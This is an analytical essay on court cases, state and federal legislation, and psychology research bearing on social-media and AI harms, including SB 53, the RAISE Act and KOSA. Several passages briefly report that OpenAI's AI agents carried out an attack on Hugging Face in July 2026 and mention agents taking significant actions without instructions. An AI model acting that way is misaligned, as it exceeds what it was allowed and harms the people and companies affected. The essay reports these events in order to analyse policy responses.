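On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified as Kaley or KGM. She said she had used YouTube and Instagram addictively from a young age and that this contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

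Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore attacked the design of the apps, including endless feeds and videos that play automatically. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

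Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Even if that is true, it doesn't undermine the verdict, because under California law a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm but need not be its only cause. The jury could have accepted that Kaley had other troubles and still found against Meta.

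Jurors also found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. Internal records matter most for this kind of finding. The jury found "malice, oppression or fraud", which California law requires a plaintiff to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for negligence. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility, or $4.2 million.

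The jury deliberated for nine days. Good Morning America reports that ten jurors sided with Kaley on every question and two with the companies. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case, so there would have been no verdict if two of the ten had changed their minds. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would appeal too.

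Thousands of similar cases are pending, and lawyers on both sides will use this one to estimate what they are worth. The jurors decided what had probably happened to one person, so their verdict doesn't settle the scientific dispute about teenagers in general. It is compatible with the small average effects that Allcott and colleagues found.

### New Mexico and the states' settlement

A state can sue a company for deceiving the public without showing that a particular person was injured. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 under its Unfair Practices Act. ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* reports that the state used internal Meta documents and testimony from former employees and experts to argue that Meta knew of risks to children while describing its services as safer than they were. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict,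 a jury agreed, finding that Meta had made misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience (Fortune, 2026).

Quartz reports that jurors found 37,500 violations under each of two provisions, a number that one juror said reflected their estimate of how many teenagers in the state were affected. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty for all 75,000 came to $375 million. State lawyers had wanted the jury to count all 208,000 of Meta's monthly teenage users in the state, which would have produced a penalty of about $2.1 billion.

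In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covers blocked roads and polluted rivers. Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to clean air or water. Biedscheid disagreed in August, comparing the platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to follow safety measures for five years. The measures include monthly limits on teenagers' use and a ban on sexualised chatbot conversations with children, which Meta's leaked rulebook had allowed.

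A nuisance order is meant to end a continuing harm, so it can require a defendant to prevent future injuries as well as pay for past ones. But Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because he thought such an order could violate the First Amendment and Section 230. The Los Angeles jury had made Meta pay for a design that included the same features. Higher courts will have to decide whether a company can owe damages for a feature that a judge cannot order it to change.

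Meta said it would appeal both New Mexico decisions, and the nuisance ruling looks more vulnerable. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. That ruling doesn't bind New Mexico's courts, but it shows that other judges have refused to extend nuisance law in this way.

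New Mexico won a far larger penalty over the Cambridge Analytica affair. In September 2026 another jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta were misleading, according to The Indian Express' *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds*. The jury counted more than 43 million violations, about 20 for each of the state's 2.1 million people, and in October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion, or roughly $580 per violation. Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* quotes Meta's lawyer objecting that the jury had not found that "any New Mexican heard or saw these statements, or was harmed by them".

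That is a strong argument against the amount, since the count must include infants and people who never used Facebook, but a weaker one against liability, because laws of this type punish the deception itself. Such a law could apply to an AI company that misdescribed its safety tests to customers, even if its model never hurt anyone.

The largest case settled before a verdict. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in Oakland, California, over harm to teenagers and the collection of data from children under 13. On 26 August 2026, a week into the trial at which Arturo Béjar testified, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to 47 states, including some that had sued separately. Boston 25 News later gave the totals as 48 states and $18 billion. A $17 billion payment averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of the $201 billion in revenue that the Los Angeles Times' *Meta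 to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) gives for 2025.

Meta denied the states' allegations, and the settlement doesn't establish whether they are true. But it gives outsiders a way to monitor Meta that the verdicts do not. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta must accept an independent auditor with broad access to its information and the right to talk to the attorneys general. Meta is also under an injunction against misleading statements about its safety features. If another of its public claims contradicts its internal records, the states could learn this from the auditor instead of a leak.

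### How an internal message becomes evidence

Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom that a lawyer offers as proof of what it asserts, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Without exceptions, this rule would exclude most internal messages.

The hearsay rule most useful to plaintiffs covers a party's own statements. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a lawyer can use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's work and was made while the employee still worked there. The employer has little basis for objecting that it can't question its own staff. In the school districts' case, Insurance Journal reports, the plaintiffs quote TikTok officials boasting that the National PTA, a parents' organisation they had sponsored, would "do whatever we want". Because the rule applies only against the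 speaker's employer, it lets the districts use that message against TikTok but not against Meta.

The hearsay rule has a separate exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record at or near the time of the events it describes, as a regular part of the company's work. A survey that researchers run every few months probably qualifies, while an angry late-night message probably doesn't. A lawyer can also offer a document solely to show that executives had received a warning. The hearsay rule doesn't apply to that use, because the warning matters even if it was mistaken.

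Some documents repeat what outsiders said, and the document and the outsider's statement each need their own justification as evidence. A Facebook memo about complaints from Polish politicians is Facebook's statement, but the complaints themselves are not, because the politicians didn't work for Facebook. A jury could use the memo as evidence that Facebook heard the complaints, but probably not as evidence that the politicians' posts had become more negative.

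California's state courts apply a narrower rule than federal courts do. The speaker must have had authority to speak for the company on the subject, which a senior executive usually has and a junior researcher often doesn't. A researcher's chat message might therefore reach a jury in federal court but not in California state court, unless the lawyers found another exception.

Lawyers also have to show that a document is genuine. This is usually easy if the company handed it over in discovery, and harder with a photograph of a screen.

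These rules favour the evidence from platform insiders. A jury couldn't rely on the Washington Post's anonymous quotations to decide whether OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. If a tester had made the same complaint in a work message, a lawyer could obtain the message and use it against OpenAI. Jacob Coxon addressed the New York City Council after he left Anthropic, so the rule on employees' statements doesn't cover what he said there, and he would have to testify again in court. A judge might well stop him from giving a probability of human extinction, since federal courts require expert opinions to come from reliable methods.

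Legal privilege can keep a document from the jury. It protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a survey result just by copying in a lawyer. This matters for Jason Sattizahn's claim that Meta's lawyers supervised sensitive research after 2021. When the federal judge in Oakland approved the states' settlement, she raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

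### California's Senate Bill 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the two state laws written for the kind of warning AI insiders give. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

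This definition excludes most of the harm that has occurred. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over a year would not meet it, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. Harm like Instagram's effect on teenagers would not meet it either, however many were harmed. The attack on Hugging Face was of a kind the definition lists, but it did far less damage than the threshold requires.

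Since 2026, California has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. An OpenAI employee who says that managers skipped a test required by the framework is now describing a violation of law, not just a broken promise, and the state can prove the violation without showing that the model was dangerous. But developers have 30 days to publish a material change to their framework and their reasons for it, so a company could drop a requirement, launch a model without the test, and announce the change afterwards.

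SB 53 also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely but wrongly called a risk low would probably not be in violation if the company's tests supported that claim at the time.

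Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, up to $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception in late changes to the bill. A company that would lose $10 million by delaying a launch has little financial reason to fear a $1 million penalty, though the publicity and the investigation may worry it more.

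The law protects employees from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's rules on frameworks, reports and public statements. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's investigation.

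Newspapers and outside researchers are not on that list. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had communicated with Ryan Greenblatt, who was neither an official nor a colleague, so these provisions would not have protected their messages to him, whatever the messages contained.

Tech Policy Press argues that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is too high for a whistleblower to prove and lets companies dispute every phrase. The objection is fair for an employee who fears a disaster, but it matters much less for one who has seen a violation, because she doesn't have to show that anyone was at risk.

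The definition of a protected employee is a bigger problem for both. The new section covers only staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear which staff that includes. Late changes to the bill removed protection for contractors. An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but that law is less useful for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think much will depend on how the state interprets the text.

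### New York's law and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, the final version requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report rather than the 15 days California generally allows. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

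The RAISE Act has no employee protections of its own, but New York's general labour law already protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers former employees and many contractors, and has no 50-person threshold. New York may protect an AI worker better on this point than California, which wrote a special law.

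The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which six senators from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, would extend similar protection to the whole country. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell officials, Congress or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. A worker who won her case would get her job back and double her lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

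The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* also covers any security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire the most advanced AI systems, by theft or otherwise. William Saunders's complaint about access controls at OpenAI would fit this clause well, and he would not need to show that a theft had occurred or forecast one.

Twenty-two groups supported the bill in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In July 2026, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill in committee, with no recorded activity there.

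### A skipped test and nobody hurt

Suppose a woman in California evaluates models for a large AI developer whose published framework requires a biological weapons test before each launch. To meet a deadline, managers release a model without running the test. The model has not hurt anyone. Its system card states that staff completed every required assessment, but she has seen the launch record.

| Route | What somebody would have to show | Likely result |
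|---|---|---|
| Negligence lawsuit | An injury that the company caused | Fails, because there is no injury |
| State lawsuit for deceiving consumers | A misleading statement to the public | Possible, because of the system card |
| SB 53 penalty | The framework required the test and the company didn't run it | Strong case; up to $1 million, and as much again for the false statement |
| SB 53 job protection | Reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law | Strong case, if she reports to someone on the list |
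| RAISE Act penalty | A similar breach by a developer that the act covers | None for a launch before 2027 |
| Federal bill | Reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger, or a breach of federal law | No protection unless Congress passes it, and doubtful even then |

Her best course is to report the violation without claiming that the model is dangerous. She doesn't know whether it would have failed the skipped test. If only one model in 20 would fail, she would struggle to call the danger from this one "specific". The launch record proves the violation whatever the result would have been.

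For the same reason, the federal bill would help her less than its broad wording suggests. Unless a federal law required the test, she would have to rely on the danger she can't demonstrate. If managers had skipped a check on whether thieves could copy the model, and she had found a real weakness, the security clause would protect her.

Her managers might reply that whoever wrote the system card honestly thought the test had taken place. If that belief was reasonable, the good-faith exception would excuse the statement but not the missing test. If the company dismissed her, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

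Suppose that a year later a terrorist uses the model to make a weapon, and the victims sue. The launch record is strong evidence of fault, but the victims must also show that the test would probably have prevented their injuries. If the test had a 60% chance of revealing the danger, and managers had an 80% chance of acting on that result, the chance of prevention was 48%. That falls short of the usual standard of more likely than not, so the victims would lose on causation. The attorney general, however, could have sued for a penalty as soon as the model was released.

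## Victims, future risk and the political response

California can now penalise a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety framework even if nobody gets hurt, and its legislators had to pass that law without a dead or injured person to cite. The record of legislation since 2021 fits poorly with the theory that politicians act for victims and ignore forecasts, which would lead many people to expect such laws to be rare. Early experiments on charitable giving seemed to support that theory, but later ones have mostly undermined it.

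### Identified and statistical lives

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling drew the basic distinction between identified and statistical lives. If a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, he wrote, many strangers will mail small donations. If hospitals need a sales tax to avoid a slight rise in preventable deaths, hardly anyone will write a cheque. The girl is an identified life, while the patients are statistical lives because nobody can say which of them will die.

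*Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) lists four differences between an identifiable victim and people who face a statistical risk. News reports make the identifiable victim vivid. She is certain to die without help, while each of the others only might. She is the only person at risk, so saving her saves everyone in the group. And people decide whether to help her after something has gone wrong, when they can also ask who is to blame. When Jenni and Loewenstein asked people to rate scenarios that varied these factors, the share of those at risk who could be saved mattered most. On that account, 120 deaths seem worse when they are everyone aboard one plane than when they are 120 of the millions who fly each year.

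In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter showed a photograph of a girl and described her, and the other gave facts about hunger in Africa. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

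| Average gift | Letter about one girl | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson first | $1.36 | $1.26 |

Teaching people about their inconsistency halved gifts to the girl and hardly changed gifts in response to the statistics, so it made people less generous overall. But each group had only about 30 people, and the two letters differed in many ways besides whether they identified someone.

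*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. With groups of equal size, this equals a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.06 by which people's mood improved when they left Facebook. The effect was reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when an appeal for money included a photograph of one poor child.

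Maier and colleagues later ran their own version of the Pennsylvania experiment and found no effect. In the original, identifying the victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, gives the new estimate as 0.0%, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit is 0.3%. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the studies that Lee and Feeley had pooled and found an average correlation of about 0.002 after allowing for journals' preference for positive results.

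The effect of one child's photograph on donations is too unreliable to explain what legislatures do, though such a photograph may still raise money in some appeals. Donations are also a poor guide to legislation, since in some experiments about policy, people who read about one person in need supported public help less than people who read statistics about the whole problem.

### Naming a victim and dating a harm

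People who contrast victims with forecasts are usually distinguishing harms both by whether anyone can identify the victim and by whether the harm has happened yet.

| | Has happened | Has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identified victim | Adam Raine's death | The death of Schelling's girl if nobody pays for the operation |
| Unidentified victims | The 13% of young teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in a week | Human extinction caused by AI |

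Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, came close to isolating the effect of identifying a victim. In a laboratory game, people who had kept their money could give some to people who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by a number. They gave more if the experimenters had already drawn the recipient's number than if the draw was about to happen. A housing charity raised more when its letter said it had already selected a family than when it said it would select one, although neither letter described the family. The need was the same in both cases, so the timing of the harm can't explain the difference. Because later studies of identified victims found so little effect, these results need repeating with larger samples.

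Timing may have its own effect. In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, a set of ten studies with 9,187 participants, Erlandsson (2021) distinguishes a preference for people who already need help from a preference for identified people.

Haugen's evidence described harm that had already happened, but mostly to unidentified people. She brought percentages and internal messages to the Senate, and grieving parents supplied names later. Senators from both parties began work on a bill within months of her disclosures, which suggests that politicians did not need identified victims in order to act.

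### The Kids Online Safety Act

Haugen testified on 5 October 2021 to a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, its senior Republican. In February 2022 the two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children.

Bereaved parents became the best-known campaigners for the Kids Online Safety Act. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, parents sat behind Mark Zuckerberg holding photographs of their children, and he turned round and apologised for what they had been through. Six months later the Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3. House leaders never brought it to a final vote, and it expired when that Congress ended. The Senate vote is the best evidence that victims influenced politicians, although some senators may have found it easy to support a bill they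 expected the House to stop.

The House passed its own measure, the KIDS Act, on 29 June 2026. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) gives the vote as 267 to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill had 11 votes to spare. The KIDS Act would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. The duty of care in the Senate's bill also covers eating disorders, depression and anxiety, which are much closer to what the leaked Instagram slides described.

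Free-speech groups object to the duty of care, arguing that a platform can't reliably prevent depression without removing lawful posts that might upset someone. They also dislike the House bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned that under it companies would have to collect more personal data to work out which users are minors. Supporters of the duty of care rely partly on leaked and court-ordered documents. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, argued that the House bill would shield companies from responsibility for harms they knew about from their own records.

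*Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved KOSA unanimously on 5 August. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul, one of the three senators who voted against the bill in 2024, objected. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress in November to pass the Senate version. They argued that their settlement with Meta could not protect children on other companies' platforms.

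That settlement gave the attorneys general some of what Congress had failed to enact. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on teenagers' night-time access, daily use and notifications, along with age verification. Meta's internal records and former employees' testimony thus had a practical effect through the courts while the federal bill was stalled.

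Other countries legislated sooner. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023, a year after a coroner found that social media had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. British ministers had begun planning the law before Haugen spoke, so her evidence can't have prompted it. Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since December 2025. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a minimum age of 15 in September 2026. Legislators in all these places could read the same leaked documents and point to similar deaths. The results probably differed more because of constitutional law and parliamentary procedure than because of the strength of the evidence.

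### Parents' testimony about chatbots

On 16 September 2025, Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee about the death of his son Adam. Megan Garcia also testified. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. A mother from Texas testified without using her name.

Companies reacted before Congress did. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI announced it was building software to estimate users' ages. In October, Character.AI said it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s. A day earlier, Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, so the threat of legislation may have had some effect even though the bill was far from passing.

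By August 2026 the House had included parental controls for chatbots in the KIDS Act. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the Senate committee that approved KOSA advanced four child-safety bills in all, aimed at addictive design and chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless", and the two chambers still had not agreed in November.

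California acted faster. Both houses of its legislature had passed Senate Bill 243, which became the state's first chatbot law, before the U.S. Senate hearing, so the hearing can't explain the law. It requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. The same day, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm. Legislators had heard about the same deaths when they passed both bills, so the deaths can't explain why only one became law.

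A year later Newsom signed a tougher law, SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law". Its main requirements, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026), are that operators find out users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children, prepare for crises, and pay for independent safety audits. Intentional violations can cost $15,000 per affected child. Newsom also signed AB 1709, which bars platforms from offering addictive features such as autoplay to under-16s.

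Nebraska's legislature unanimously passed a milder chatbot law in April 2026 that requires platforms to tell children when they are talking to AI and to remind them periodically. HPPR's *After failing to pass online protections for minors, Kansas lawmakers appear eager* (2026) notes that the same bill protected farmers' data, so the vote doesn't measure support for the chatbot rules alone.

### Laws that followed forecasts

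The June 2024 Right to Warn letter came out while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed the bill, and two of the letter's signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised their former employer's position. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it regulated models based on their size rather than on how people used them.

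Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53. It dropped the shutdown requirement and relied mainly on published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Anthropic endorsed it. Sixteen months after the letter, California had adopted a version of one of the letter's main requests, although nobody had died in the kind of disaster the signatories feared. The letter was only one influence, since the bill's author, Scott Wiener, had introduced SB 1047 before the letter was published.

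The European Union went further with its AI Act, which became law in 2024 and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Legislators agreed to this requirement before any such model had caused a disaster.

### Autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 reached far more people than the 2024 letter had. It drew more than 115 million views, though that number can include repeat views by one person and doesn't show how many people believed him. Within weeks, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new ones without independent safeguards.

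In September, President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". Later that month, on the 29th, he and leading AI executives signed an accord on the safety of the most advanced models. The accord was voluntary, which makes it easier to reconcile with his earlier remark. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two binding AI safety bills in the same month that Rand Paul stopped KOSA. The bills about future danger thus failed at a similar point in the Senate to KOSA, which had hundreds of bereaved supporters.

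New York's city council questioned company representatives under oath on 5 October. A city has little power over how companies train AI models, so the hearing mattered mainly for the answers it put on record. The record gives the exact wording, date and speaker of each answer, so people can check the answers against any internal documents that emerge later.

Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the force's head, Jay Clayton, promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about recent security incidents. On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions without instructions, according to Gen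 Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The agencies were responding to the kind of action OpenAI's agents took against Hugging Face in July rather than to Coxon's warning about extinction.

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is weak evidence that they feared a catastrophe, because the question combined two subjects. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could have given the same answer as one who feared extinction.

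### Do victims move politics?

| Disclosure or event | Identified victims | First binding US law on the subject afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Haugen's testimony, October 2021 | Few in her files; parents came forward later | California's design code for children's online services, September 2022; a federal judge blocked it a year later |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | None | SB 53, September 2025 |
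| Parents' testimony about chatbots, September 2025 | Yes | SB 243, October 2025, already through the legislature |
| Attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's post, July and September 2026 | A company, but no injured person | None by the end of November 2026 |

Sympathetic victims have been neither necessary nor sufficient for passing legislation. KOSA's supporters could point to such victims, yet the bill was still not law nearly five years after its introduction, while SB 53 passed without any. Attention to catastrophic risk then rose sharply in 2026, although no named person had died from it.

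The July attack, however, was a concrete event with a date, a culprit and a victim that could describe what it had found on its own computers. Jenni and Loewenstein's point about blame may fit here better than their point about sympathy, because legislators can summon the company responsible for a past event and ask what it knew, but can only ask witnesses to guess about a future one. It would be a mistake to attribute the political response to the attack alone, because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, more capable models and further disclosures all came within about ten weeks of it.

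Four cases are too few to show whether having victims makes strong laws more likely. If exactly two of the four had produced strong laws, they would be the two with grieving parents one time in six by chance alone. Most bills in Congress fail whatever their subject, so KOSA's failure doesn't show that the parents had no influence, and without them the bill might never have reached a vote.

Lobbying is the most obvious of several other influences that varied from case to case. In Kansas, a bill to make app stores verify users' ages passed the state Senate and won a House committee's support in 2026, but the full House never took it up. HPPR reports that a succession of technology lobbyists spoke to House members around the time of the bill's March hearing. In Washington, Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) includes a photograph of Zuckerberg after a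 meeting in the Senate majority leader's office on 26 March, the day after the Los Angeles verdict against Meta. Neither fact proves that lobbying stopped a bill. Companies lobby hardest against bills that look likely to pass, so even ineffective lobbying would often come just before a close defeat.

Cost and industry agreement explain more of the political response. Newsom signed the milder chatbot bill and vetoed the stricter one, and he had similarly signed SB 53 after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. Publishing a safety framework or reminding a child that a chatbot isn't human costs companies little, while redesigning a feed or delaying a model costs far more. Industry agreement may partly result from low costs, since legislators often weaken a bill to reduce opposition. Low costs and industry agreement also help explain why the White House accord came so quickly.

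Partisanship is harder to assess. KOSA has sponsors from both parties, and a single Republican could still block it. Trump's dismissal of AI safety fears made it politically riskier for Republicans to support safety measures, but Florida's Republican leaders sued OpenAI, and a Republican is one of the three chairs of a new House AI safety caucus. If the next Congress passes an AI safety law, the change of majority will be at least as plausible an explanation as the insider disclosures. The FRONTIER Act is already an example of this difficulty, since its Democratic author is adding stricter reporting and audit rules and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

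### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harm?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do damage even if politicians ignore them. In June 2023 the journal Nature argued in an editorial that talk of an AI doomsday was drawing attention away from existing harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. On this view attention is limited, so a senator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for teenagers harmed by chatbots. Companies might even welcome the distraction, because discussion of a hypothetical disaster costs them less than a lawsuit over harm that has already happened.

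Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

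That last result doesn't fit easily with the idea that people respond mainly to the share of those at risk who would be harmed. By that measure, extinction should worry them most, because it would kill everyone. They may have thought extinction unlikely, or doubted that anyone knew how to prevent it.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that hearing about one danger makes people forget the other. They are less informative about small effects. If one experiment had 3,600 participants in four equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.09 standard deviations either way. Reading a few headlines is also very different from following months of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi measured the concern of ordinary people, but the critics worry at least as much about legislators, journalists and research funders, whose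 time and money are limited.

California's record gives some evidence that legislators concerned with catastrophic AI risk still pay attention to present harms. SB 53 leaves out most of the harm that chatbots have caused, but the legislature passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, in the same session, and Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53. In autumn 2026, when fear of catastrophe was at its height, he signed more than a dozen bills to protect children online, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November cited children's use of AI products as a further reason to pass KOSA.

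The alarm about extinction may still have crowded out some such bills and lawsuits, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Crowding out is most likely at agencies with small technical staffs. The FTC's investigators, for instance, can't spend the same hours on the Hugging Face attack and on chatbots that talk to children. The agency's records of staff assignments before and after July 2026 would show whether work on one had displaced work on the other.
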